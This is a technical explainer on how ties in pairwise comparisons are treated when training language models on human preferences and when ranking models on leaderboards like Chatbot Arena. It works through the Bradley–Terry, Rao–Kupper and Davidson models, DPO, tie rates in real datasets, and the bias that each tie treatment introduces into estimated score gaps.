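# Handling ties in language-model preference training and leaderboards

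## How comparisons become scores, and where ties fit

In preference training, developers adjust a language model towards the answers people prefer. Leaderboards rank finished models. Both rely on comparisons in which a judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The judge is either a person or a second language model, called a model judge. A statistical model, usually the Bradley–Terry model, then turns thousands of these verdicts into scores. Bradley–Terry allows only a win or a loss, but judges often say the two answers are equally good, so whoever computes the scores has to decide how to handle ties.

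### One prompt, two equal answers

*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback-binarized, a public dataset widely used for preference training. The prompt asks what activity Ninette de Valois was involved in professionally. One answer describes de Valois as a ballet dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet in London, and adds a line putting its confidence at 95%. The other gives the same facts in a different order, without the extra line. GPT-4, as the judge, scored both at 8.5, but the dataset lists the first answer as preferred over the second.

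A developer who trains on that label teaches a model to favour one of two answers that the judge found no difference between. Leaving the pair out avoids this but discards a comparison that somebody paid for. A leaderboard operator has a similar problem when a visitor compares answers from two competing models and votes "tie". The operator has to decide whether that vote counts in the ranking.

Votes that name no winner are common. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models in what is called a battle. They can vote for either model, declare a tie, or reject both answers as bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted 1,795,852 blind battles between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors chose "tie" in 18.7% of them and "both are bad" in another 17.0%.

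### From verdicts to a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual route from comparisons to training. A developer takes a model that already follows instructions and samples two answers to each prompt. A labeller marks the better one, and the dataset stores the prompt, the winner and the loser. A pair is decisive if the labeller found one answer better, and tied if the labeller found the two equally good or the developer treats them as equally good. Because the format requires a winner and a loser, it suits only decisive pairs.

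The developer then trains a reward model on the pairs. This is usually a copy of the language model with one extra layer on top, which reduces a prompt and an answer to a single number. What connects those numbers to the labellers' verdicts is the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of winning depend only on the reward gap d, which is the first answer's score minus the second's:

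P(first wins) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. A score gap d of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73.1% and a gap of 3 gives 95.3%. d is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, so its units are log-odds. A gap of 1 means odds of e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities.

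Training fits scores that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible by minimising the log loss, −log σ(d), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. The loss is 0.693 if the reward model scores both answers equally, 0.313 if the winner leads by 1, and 1.313 if the winner trails by 1. The steepness of the loss, σ(−d), sets how hard a pair pushes the two scores apart. It is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. Because it never reaches zero, a pair with a recorded winner always pushes for a larger gap. Only other data or some restraint on the training can stop this, which is awkward for a pair like the two ballet answers.

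### DPO and its implicit reward

In the older form of preference training, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence from the reference model, the model training started from.

KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over answers the trained model produces, of the logarithm of the trained model's probability for the answer divided by the reference model's. It is zero if the two models behave identically. If the reference model chose evenly between two answers and the trained model now gives the first one 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. Penalizing this divergence keeps the language model close to the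 kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and discourages it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model, which they called direct preference optimization, or DPO. They start from the fact that the penalised objective has a known best solution. For a prompt x and an answer y with reward r, the ideal model's probability is

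π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r/β) / Z(x)

The ideal model takes the reference model's probability, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities of all answers add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r = β log [π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the reward for one answer is subtracted from the reward for another answer to the same prompt. The rest of each reward, called DPO's implicit reward, is β times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. The reward gap, d, is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. DPO trains the language model directly on the same loss, −log σ(d).

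If β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the winning answer and halved that of the losing one, the gap is 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693), or about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53.5% chance of winning. For a gap of 1, the ratio between the two probabilities has to change by a factor of e^10, roughly 22,000. A relative change of about 10% per token over a hundred tokens is enough, because the probability of an answer is a product over all its tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes).

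Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that this expression for the gap comes from the penalised objective and does not depend on Bradley–Terry. A developer can therefore build a tie-aware version of DPO by keeping the implicit reward and replacing the formula that turns a gap into outcome probabilities.

### The same model on a leaderboard

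To rank language models, a leaderboard operator fits the Bradley–Terry model with language models in place of answers. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) notes that Bradley–Terry underlies both Chatbot Arena's ranking and most reward models. A reward model scores one answer to one prompt, whereas a leaderboard gives each language model a single score across all prompts. Using a single score is a strong assumption. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, the scores imply that A beats C at 6 to 1, even if A and C have never been compared.

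Leaderboards usually print these scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. *ArtifactArena*, a tournament between artifacts that language models have built, gives the conversion (*ArtifactArena*, 2026):

rating = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × score

One log-odds unit equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The starting value is arbitrary because only differences between scores matter, and *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses 1500. Without ties, a 100-point lead predicts that the stronger model wins 64% of its battles against the weaker one, and a 10-point lead predicts 51.4%.

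### Why a tie has no probability

Under Bradley–Terry, the first side wins with probability σ(d) and the second with probability σ(−d). These probabilities add up to 1 for every value of d, so the model gives a tie zero probability. Even when two answers have the same score, it predicts that each wins half the time.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that maximize the product of the probabilities of all the recorded verdicts. A single tie entered as a tie would have probability zero, which would make the whole product zero whatever the scores. Anyone with ties in the data therefore has to change either the data or the model.

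Statisticians faced the problem of ties long before language models existed. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, reprints the results of a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time. Of the 300 verdicts, 43 were "no preference". Early trials of the two extensions of Bradley–Terry that researchers now apply to language models used this data.

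### The Rao–Kupper model

Rao and Kupper, in 1967, started from the limits of the judge. A person whose senses are too blunt to register a small difference will report none, so they gave the judge what they called a "threshold of sensory perception". Agresti sets out the mechanism in a general form. The judge perceives the true gap d plus some random error, which follows the logistic distribution. If the perceived difference is above a threshold α, the judge declares the first side the winner. If it is below −α, the second side wins. Anything in between is a tie:

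P(first wins) = σ(d − α)

P(second wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = whatever remains

Many papers report the tie parameter as ν = e^α instead of α. Evenly matched sides tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1). At ν = 1, the threshold α is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. At ν = 3, or α = 1.10, evenly matched sides tie half the time. Chen, Yang and colleagues use that value, assuming that equal answers should tie as often as not. Guo and colleagues set α to 0.5, which makes equal answers tie only about 24% of the time.

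With ν = 3 and a gap of 0, each side wins with probability σ(−1.10), or 25%, and the remaining 50% of comparisons are ties. At a gap of 1, the first side wins with probability σ(1 − 1.10), or 47.5%, and the second wins with probability σ(−1 − 1.10), or 10.9%. The remaining comparisons, about 41.5%, are ties.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) applies a threshold model to a survey of 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics. For every pairing of six foreign universities, the students said which one they would rather spend time at. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Cattelan fitted a close relative of the Rao–Kupper model, with normal instead of logistic error, to all fifteen pairings. It predicts 61% for London, 28% for Paris and 11% for no preference, against actual shares of 61%, 30% and 9%. Some mismatch is expected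 because the model uses a single threshold for all fifteen pairings.

### The Davidson model

Under Bradley–Terry, the ratio of wins to losses is e^d to 1 at a gap of d. Davidson designed his 1970 model to keep that ratio when ties are allowed, in line with the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options depend only on their own strengths. The Rao–Kupper model changes the ratio. In the example above, at a gap of 1, it gives 4.35 wins per loss instead of 2.72.

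Davidson's second requirement concerned the ties themselves. Their probability should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, that is, to the square root of their product. Together the two requirements fix the proportions of the three outcomes:

win : tie : loss = e^d : 2ν e^(d/2) : 1

Here ν is again the tie parameter, though on a different scale from Rao and Kupper's. Setting it to 0 removes ties and gives the Bradley–Terry model. Evenly matched sides tie with probability ν/(1 + ν), so they tie half the time when ν = 1. With that value, wins, ties and losses at a gap of 0 are in the proportions 1 : 2 : 1, or 25%, 50% and 25%. At a gap of 1 the proportions are 2.72 : 3.30 : 1, or 38.7%, 47.0% and 14.3%.

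Excluding ties, 38.7 wins to 14.3 losses is a win rate of 73.1%, the same as Bradley–Terry gives for a gap of 1. So in Davidson's model, the tie parameter doesn't affect each side's chance of winning when there is no tie. For ν = 1, the model's probabilities are the same as if the judge held two independent Bradley–Terry contests, each with half the gap, and declared a tie whenever each side won one.

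Papers define the tie parameter differently, so its values aren't always directly comparable. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the factor of 2, so equally strong chatbots tie half the time when the parameter is 2. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) also leaves out the factor and calls the parameter δ.

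### The two models side by side

The percentages below use ν = 3 for Rao–Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson. The rows for a gap of 3, about 520 Elo points, cover sides that are far apart.

| Model | Gap d | First wins | Tie | Second wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0 | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Rao–Kupper | 0 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Davidson | 0 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Bradley–Terry | 1 | 73.1% | 0% | 26.9% |
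| Rao–Kupper | 1 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| Davidson | 1 | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |
| Bradley–Terry | 3 | 95.3% | 0% | 4.7% |
| Rao–Kupper | 3 | 87.0% | 11.4% | 1.6% |
| Davidson | 3 | 66.8% | 29.8% | 3.3% |

The two tie-aware models make the same predictions for equal sides, but their predictions diverge as the gap d grows. The probability of a tie falls roughly as e^(−d) under Rao–Kupper and as e^(−d/2) under Davidson, so Davidson's model still predicts ties in almost a third of comparisons between sides that are 3 units apart. Among decisive verdicts, a gap of 1 corresponds to an 81% win rate in this Rao–Kupper model and a 73% win rate in Davidson's, so scores from the two models are not directly comparable.

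### Four things to do with a tie

Three of the four available treatments alter the data to fit the Bradley–Terry model: ignoring ties, dividing them equally and dividing them at random. All three are old, and *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments*, a Virginia Tech thesis, lists them as the earlier methods. The fourth treatment changes the model instead of the data.

- Discarding removes tied pairs and fits the scores to decisive pairs only. According to Chen, Yang and colleagues, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 did this when they trained with DPO, dropping pairs whose two responses were similar.
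- A half-win enters the tie as half a win and half a loss for each side. This is Chatbot Arena's convention. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* follows it by entering each tied battle twice at half weight, once with each side as the winner.
- An arbitrary winner turns the tie into an ordinary decisive pair, as happened to the two answers about Ninette de Valois. The loss then pushes their scores apart like those of any other pair.
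- A tie-aware model, such as Rao–Kupper or Davidson, gives the tie a probability of its own. A training objective built on such a model is a tie-aware loss. It needs a value for the tie parameter, which a leaderboard operator can estimate from the votes along with the scores, and which Chen, Yang and colleagues simply fixed in advance.

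## Deciding which comparisons count as ties

All four treatments start from a set of tied pairs. The options the judge had and what the developer did with the verdicts determine which pairs are in that set, so the same two answers can be a tie in one dataset and a win in another.

### The "tie" and "both are bad" buttons

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor who can't choose between the first two answers can keep chatting until they prefer one model. The "tie" and "both are bad" buttons are for visitors who remain unsure, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

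A "tie" vote records only that the visitor named no winner. It doesn't establish that the two models are equally able. Both answers to an easy question may have been correct, or each may have had strengths the other lacked. The visitor may also have been unable to tell which of two technical answers was right, or may have lost interest.

Visitors who choose "Both are bad" also judge that neither answer met their standard, but they may still think one was worse. For example, someone who asks for a program could fairly choose this option if one answer crashes at once and the other fails on its last line, although the second is closer to working. The share of these votes can also rise while the models stay the same, if visitors become harder to please, and Chen and colleagues argue that they did.

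In the public file of Chatbot Arena votes, the winner field holds one of the two models, "tie" or "tie (bothbad)", according to *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026). The paper analyses the file's 1,799,991 votes and scores both kinds of tie as one half. Other researchers merge the two tie labels or drop one of them, so published tie rates for arenas vary widely.

Two more sources give tie rates for arenas. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses three public datasets: LMArena (55 text models), SearchArena (13 search agents) and VisionArena (17 models that also read images). *RSI Arena* (2026) reports on a four-day arena, held online and at the COLM 2026 conference, that offered the same four voting options as Chatbot Arena.

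| Votes | Number | Share counted as ties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, May 2023 to August 2024 | 1,795,852 | 18.7% "tie", 17.0% "both are bad" | Chen and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena, as of September 2024 | 1,374,996 | 20.4% | Ameli and colleagues |
| A public release of Chatbot Arena conversations | not given | 29.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| LMArena, SearchArena and VisionArena, 2025 | 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 | about 30–40% in each | Tang and colleagues |
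| RSI Arena, 2026 | 1,291 | 12.3% "tie", 10.0% "both are bad" | *RSI Arena* |

Much of the spread probably comes from the second button, "both are bad". Without those votes, the first row would have 22.5% ties, close to the 20.4% in the second row. With them, it has 35.7%, within the range Tang and colleagues report.

Tie rates also depend on which models are compared. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) calculated the tie rate for each pair of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes between them. The median was 11.4%, but it rose to 21.1% for pairs that split their decisive votes almost evenly. Chiang and colleagues schedule more battles between models of similar strength because those rankings are the hardest to settle. Going by these figures, that policy also produces more ties.

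The rule for a valid vote also affects which comparisons count as ties. The organisers of RSI Arena threw out votes from people who had not had time to read both answers, and their checks cut the total from 1,685 votes to 1,291. Visitors can also leave without voting. The dataset from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, has 641,277 conversation turns but only about 208,000 reactions. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) drops both ties and unvoted turns from this data, which is harmless in a study of decisive votes. Anyone counting ties has to separate the two, because a visitor who left without voting expressed no view.

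### Graded scales and split votes

Some developers ask judges how much better the winner is. The scale might run from "much better" through "slightly better" to "about the same" in the middle. A judge who notices a faint difference could reasonably pick "slightly better" or "about the same", so the tie rate depends partly on the instructions and the wording of the options.

Removing the middle option doesn't get rid of ties. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 40,476 human-labelled comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale of −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, with no zero, where −1 and 1 mean that one answer is slightly better. Annotators could also answer that neither response was valid, and a single such vote removed the pair from the dataset.

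For each remaining pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed most. If those scores differed by more than 2, they discarded the pair. Otherwise, they averaged the three scores and rounded the result to the nearest whole number. For some pairs the result was 0, which appears in the dataset as "A = B".

Under these rules, a pair gets a zero only when all three people vote "slightly better" but split two to one over which answer is better. Scores of −1 and 1 are already 2 apart, so scores on both sides of zero can't include a stronger preference. The average is then 0.33 or −0.33, which rounds to 0. Every "A = B" in the dataset is therefore a narrow majority for one answer, and none of the three people called the pair a tie.

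The number of annotators also changes the result. If three people vote "slightly better" and split two to one, the pair is a tie. If five people vote "slightly better", at least three must be on the same side. The rule keeps those three votes because they agree, so the pair gets a winner.

Even with the same rules, some parts of the dataset have more near-ties than others. Scores in the general, science and coding parts cluster around −2 and 2, while those in the multilingual part peak near 0. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the first three parts, and another company, Translated, supplied them for the fourth. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the answers were closer in quality. The data can't show which explanation is right. Wang and colleagues published the comparisons scored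 0 but left them out when training their reward models.

### Equal scores and small score differences

A tie can also occur when a judge scores each answer separately and the totals are equal. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback this way, with a total that combines helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well an answer expresses its level of confidence. Both answers about Ninette de Valois, for example, got 8.5. Equal totals can mean that two answers match on every criterion, or that one is more helpful and the other more honest. Rounding to one decimal adds more ties, because 8.46 and 8.54 both become 8.5.

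UltraFeedback has four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, which makes six pairs per prompt and about 383,000 pairs in all. Guo and colleagues found that the two answers had identical scores in 17.0% of these pairs. The share was 12.1% in the binarized version, where every pair has a labeled winner, so about one in eight of its "preferred" labels reflects no difference in score.

A developer can widen the definition of a tie to include pairs whose scores differ by less than some cut-off. If a reward model's scores are in log-odds, a cut-off of 0.2 counts a pair as tied when the higher-scoring answer has less than a 55% chance of winning. The developer therefore sets the tie rate by choosing the cut-off, and the reward model's mistakes carry over into the labels.

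In HH-RLHF, a dataset of over 160,000 comparisons published by Anthropic, people always had to pick a winner. Other researchers trained ten reward models on it and averaged the reward gap for each pair. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) give examples of pairs with an average gap close to zero. In one, a user wants an outdoor running routine, and both answers only ask what kind of running or programme the user has in mind. The average gap is 0.0027, and it's hard to see why anyone would prefer one answer to the other.

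Another pair is less convincing as a tie. A user asks about the meaning and themes of *Oliver Twist*. One answer lists themes from the book, such as the temptations of London and Oliver as the victim of a harsh society. The other soon turns to general remarks about poverty. The average gap is 0.0, but the standard deviation across the ten reward models is 0.36, so some of them must have scored the first answer higher and others the second. A cut-off on the average would label this pair a tie even though the models' scores disagree.

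### Asking a model whether two answers are equal

HH-RLHF has no tie labels, so Liu and colleagues had two open-weight models, Llama3-70b and Qwen2-72b, add them. They gave both models the same prompt, asking whether the two responses were "equally good" and allowing only "Yes" or "No". Llama marked 847 pairs as ties, about 0.5% of the dataset, and Qwen marked 3,553, or about 2.2%.

Even if Qwen's ties include all of Llama's, at least 2,706 of Qwen's ties (76%) are pairs that Llama did not label as ties. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen applied a looser standard. Determining which model's standard was closer to people's would require human tie labels for the same pairs.

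Model judges vary just as much when they can choose a tie as a third option. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 *Guardian* science articles at a tenth of their length, then had four model judges compare every pair of summaries. When allowed to answer "Equal", the judges did so in 0% to 26% of verdicts, depending on the judge and on whether the article came before or after the summaries in the prompt. DeepSeek V3.1 almost never used the option.

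Zarei and colleagues then changed the procedure but kept the same summaries. Each judge first wrote an analysis of the summaries and then compared them separately on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. This time, the judges returned "Equal" in both presentation orders for 51–67% of these comparisons, often because they saw no difference in coherence or fluency.

### Verdicts that reverse when the answers swap places

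A model judge often favours an answer because of its position in the prompt. To check for this, a developer can show the judge the same pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. If the judge picks the first-listed answer both times, it has chosen each answer once, and the developer can record a tie.

Such reversals are common. When Zarei and colleagues offered no "Equal" option, the judges reversed their verdicts on between 24% and 53% of pairs. In a similar test on 1,120 pairs of answers, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. A developer who records every reversal as a tie could therefore triple the tie rate by switching judges.

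The layout of the prompt also has a large effect. With the article before the summaries, DeepSeek V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. With the article at the end, it did so on 7% and 26% of pairs. With both layouts DeepSeek favoured the summary next to the article, as did the other judges in most of the tests.

A reversal is weak evidence that two answers are equally good. Zarei and colleagues measured the similarity of the summaries in each pair, with a score of 1 for texts that have the same numerical representation. Pairs with reversed verdicts averaged 0.876 and pairs with stable verdicts 0.868, a negligible difference. The gap was larger for pairs that a judge called "Equal" in both orders, which averaged 0.893, against 0.865 for pairs without any "Equal" verdict. An explicit "Equal" therefore seems to be a better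 sign of a close pair than a reversal, although similar wording doesn't guarantee equal quality.

*JudgeBench*, a benchmark for model judges, offers a more direct test because each of its pairs has a correct and an incorrect answer. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with its answer key. When swapping the order of the answers didn't change the verdict, the judges were right 60–69% of the time. When it did, their first verdict was right only 47–51% of the time, no better than chance, which is a good reason to ignore the winner in those cases. But one of the two answers was still wrong, so a "tie" here means that the judge couldn't reliably identify the correct answer.

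Some reversals happen by chance. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated identical calls ten times on 80 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges and allowing them to choose a tie. The average flip rate was between 2.9% and 7.6%.

Offering "Equal" and swapping the order at the same time produces several kinds of possible tie. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's verdicts on 1,200 pairs of summaries divided as follows:

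| Verdicts in the two orders | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner both times | 48.2% |
| "Equal" both times | 12.6% |
| "Equal" once, a winner once | 26.4% |
| Winner reversed | 12.8% |

A developer who counts a pair as a tie only when it is judged "Equal" both times gets a tie rate of 12.6%. Accepting a single "Equal" raises the rate to 39.0%, and counting every pair without a consistent winner raises it to 51.8%.

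### What to store

Merging labels later is easy, but nobody can split a merged label without the original verdicts. Four kinds of record keep the choice open:

- **The raw verdict**, together with the options and instructions the judge had. For scored answers, this means the unrounded scores, with a separate score for each criterion. A developer can then change the cut-off without paying for new judgements.
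- **"Both are bad" as a label of its own**, separate from "tie" and from a missing vote. An analyst who wants to give both labels half a point can still do so, as in *Certified Corruption Budgets*.
- **The verdict in each order**, with a note of which answer came first. A single "tie" in place of the two verdicts would make the last three rows of GPT-5-mini's table indistinguishable.
- **Every annotator's vote**, including votes that a filter later removes. For a model judge, the equivalent is the result of every repeated call. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines the flip rate as the share of calls that differ from the most common verdict. Seven votes for A, two ties and one vote for B give a flip rate of 30%, which is lost if the dataset says only that A won.

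## Calculating what each treatment does to the estimated gap

Discarding ties and counting them as half-wins can produce different scores from the same verdicts. To measure the error in each method, suppose one answer leads another by a true gap of 1, and judges compare the two so often that the shares of wins, ties and losses match their probabilities.

With a single gap to fit, the Bradley–Terry model reproduces whatever win rate it receives. The estimated gap is therefore the logarithm of recorded wins over recorded losses. If W, T and L are the shares of wins, ties and losses for the better answer, the two treatments give:

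discarding: log(W / L)

half-wins: log[(W + T/2) / (L + T/2)]

Choosing a winner at random for every tie gives the same result as half-wins, because with unlimited data each side gets half the ties.

### Three accounts of how ties arise

Under the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 3, a true gap of 1 produces 47.5% wins, 41.5% ties and 10.9% losses. Discarding the ties leaves 4.35 wins per loss, so the estimated gap is log(4.35) = 1.47. Counting each tie as half a win for each side changes the split to 68.3% and 31.7%, a ratio of 2.16, which lowers the estimated gap to 0.77.

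Under the Davidson model with ν = 1, the stronger model wins 38.7% of comparisons, ties 47.0% and loses 14.3%. Discarding ties leaves 2.72 wins per loss, and the estimated gap, which is the natural log of that ratio, is exactly 1. Counting each tie as half a win for each model changes the shares to 62.2% and 37.8%, which lowers the ratio to 1.65 and the estimated gap to exactly 0.5.

Ties may also be unrelated to how close the answers are, for instance if judges vote "tie" when they get bored. Suppose 40% of comparisons tie regardless of the gap, and the rest follow Bradley–Terry. With a true gap of 1, the better answer wins 73.1% of the remaining 60%, which is 43.9% of all comparisons, and loses 16.1%. Discarding the ties recovers the gap of 1. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer gives 63.9% to 36.1%, a ratio of 1.77 and an estimated gap of 0.57.

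| How ties arise | Wins / ties / losses | Gap after discarding | Gap with half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 47.5% / 41.5% / 10.9% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 38.7% / 47.0% / 14.3% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 40% tie at any gap | 43.9% / 40% / 16.1% | 1 | 0.57 |

On the Elo scale the true lead is 174 points. The estimates run from 87 points to 255.

### Why discarding is exact under Davidson

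Davidson's model keeps wins and losses in the proportion e^d to 1, so for every gap and tie rate, the better answer's share of the decisive verdicts is e^d / (e^d + 1), or σ(d), as in Bradley–Terry. Discarding ties is therefore consistent, meaning that the estimate converges on the true gap as the number of decisive pairs grows. However, it leaves less data, which widens the standard errors.

Another way to see this comes from Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, who split Davidson's model into two steps. The first decides whether there is a winner at all. In the notation used here, the chance of that is

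cosh(d/2) / [cosh(d/2) + ν]

where cosh(x) is the average of e^x and e^(−x). The second step picks the winner, with probability σ(d). For a gap of 1 and ν = 1, there is a winner 53.0% of the time, and it is the better answer in 73.1% of those cases. Discarding ties removes the first step and leaves the second alone. The account with 40% ties at any gap has the same two steps, with a fixed probability in the first, so discarding is exact there too.

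The tie rate can depend on something other than the gap. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, Glickman (2025) examined 19,453 tournament chess games between players at most 200 rating points apart. About 39% were draws, and for a given rating difference, draws were more common between stronger players. Davidson's model can't reproduce that pattern because its tie rate depends only on the difference. Glickman's extension lets the draw rate rise with the players' average strength but keeps the tie parameters out of the ratio of wins to losses. Discarding draws therefore doesn't harm the estimated strengths, as long as the fit accounts for the advantage of playing white.

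### Why discarding stretches the gap under Rao–Kupper

The Rao–Kupper model has no such separation. Dividing its chance of a win by its chance of a loss gives

W / L = e^d × (1 + νe^d) / (ν + e^d)

The fraction on the right is greater than 1 whenever d is positive and ν is above 1. At a gap of 1 with ν = 3, it is 9.15 / 5.72, or 1.60, and its logarithm is the surplus of 0.47 in the table.

The surplus arises because the threshold turns a larger share of the worse answer's wins into ties than of the better answer's. Without a threshold, a judge would pick the better answer 73.1% of the time and the worse one 26.9%. With the threshold, those shares fall to 47.5% and 10.9%, so 35% of the better answer's wins become ties, compared with 59% of the worse answer's. The worse answer therefore wins a smaller share of the decisive verdicts than it would without the threshold, and an estimate based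 only on those verdicts overstates the gap.

As d grows, the fraction approaches ν, so the surplus can't exceed log ν, which is 1.10 here. A true gap of 3 is estimated as 3.98.

### Why half-wins shrink the gap

Counting a tie as half a point is not a mistake in itself. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* points out that a Davidson fit also does this when it matches each side's observed points to its expected points. The estimates differ because the two models predict different shares of points for the same gap. In the Davidson example, the better answer earns 62.2% of the points. Davidson's model with ν = 1 predicts that share at a gap of 1, because it predicts many ties. Bradley–Terry predicts no ties, so it gives the same share at a gap of only 0.5.

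For any pair, counting ties as half-wins pulls the win rate towards 50% in proportion to the tie rate. If the better answer wins 60% of decisive verdicts and a fifth of all verdicts are ties, its lead over 50% falls from 10 points to 8. A similar reduction appears in real votes from Chatbot Arena. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* ranked well-sampled pairs of models by how far their win rate lay from 50%. At the 10th percentile, that distance was 13.3 points with ties dropped and 10.5 with ties counted as half-wins.

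### Smaller tie rates

The examples above have more ties than most arenas. For small gaps, the effect of each treatment depends only on t, the share of ties between equal sides:

| How ties arise | Discarding multiplies the gap by | Half-wins multiply it by |
|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 1 + t | 1 − t² |
| Davidson | 1 | 1 − t |
| Constant tie rate | 1 | 1 − t |

Suppose equally matched sides tie 20% of the time. Under the Rao–Kupper model, discarding ties overestimates a small gap by 20%, while counting each tie as half a win for each side underestimates it by only 4%. Under the Davidson model, discarding ties gives the exact gap, and counting them as half-wins underestimates a small gap by 20%. The better treatment therefore depends on which of these two models better describes the judges.

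The choice of treatment makes little difference when there are few ties. In the Vienna survey that Cattelan analysed, 26 of the 303 students had no preference between London and Paris. Discarding those 26 responses or fitting a Davidson model to this one pairing gives an estimated gap of 0.71. Counting them as half-wins or fitting a Rao–Kupper model to the same pairing gives 0.65.

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both match the London–Paris shares exactly, since each has two adjustable numbers and the shares contain only two independent ones. The Rao–Kupper shares in the first table could equally have come from a Davidson judge with a gap of 1.47 and ν = 0.91. Calling 1.47 an overstatement therefore assumes that the Rao–Kupper model is right, which votes on a single pair can't establish. Testing that assumption requires comparing tie rates across pairs with different gaps. In the Chatbot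 Arena data, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found a correlation of −0.575 between a pair's tie rate and the distance of its win rate from 50%. This is evidence against a constant tie rate, but it doesn't show which of the two models is right, because ties become rarer with distance under both.

### The Liu, Ge and Zhu theorem

Many preference datasets contain no ties because the labellers had to pick a winner. Liu and colleagues worked out what this does to a reward model under three assumptions:

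- The labellers' true verdicts, ties included, follow the Rao–Kupper model, whose tie parameter they write as θ instead of ν.
- A labeller who sees a tie but has to choose picks either answer with equal probability.
- The developer fits Bradley–Terry to the resulting winners, with unlimited data.

The fitted chance of winning is then W + T/2, as with half-wins. Setting this equal to σ of the estimated gap and solving gives

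estimated gap = d − log{ [(1 + θ²)e^d + 2θ] / [2θe^d + 1 + θ²] }

For d = 1 and θ = 3, the fraction is 33.18 / 26.31, or 1.26. Its logarithm is 0.23, and the estimated gap is 0.77, as in the table. The estimate is always closer to zero than the true gap, and never on the other side of zero. As d grows, the fraction rises towards (1 + θ²) / 2θ, which gives the theorem's bound:

|estimated gap − d| ≤ log[(1 + θ²) / 2θ]

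The bound is 0.22 for θ = 2, 0.51 for θ = 3 and 0.96 for θ = 5. Liu and colleagues used 5 in most of their training experiments, and *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, also sets its tie parameter to 5. At that value, equal answers tie two thirds of the time, and a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.58.

An error of up to 0.96 is large compared with a typical gap. For the ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF, 83.6% of the average gaps lie between −0.6 and 2.94. The proportion of the gap lost is greatest when the answers are close. With θ = 3, it is about 25% for the smallest gaps, 23% at a gap of 1 and 15% at a gap of 3.

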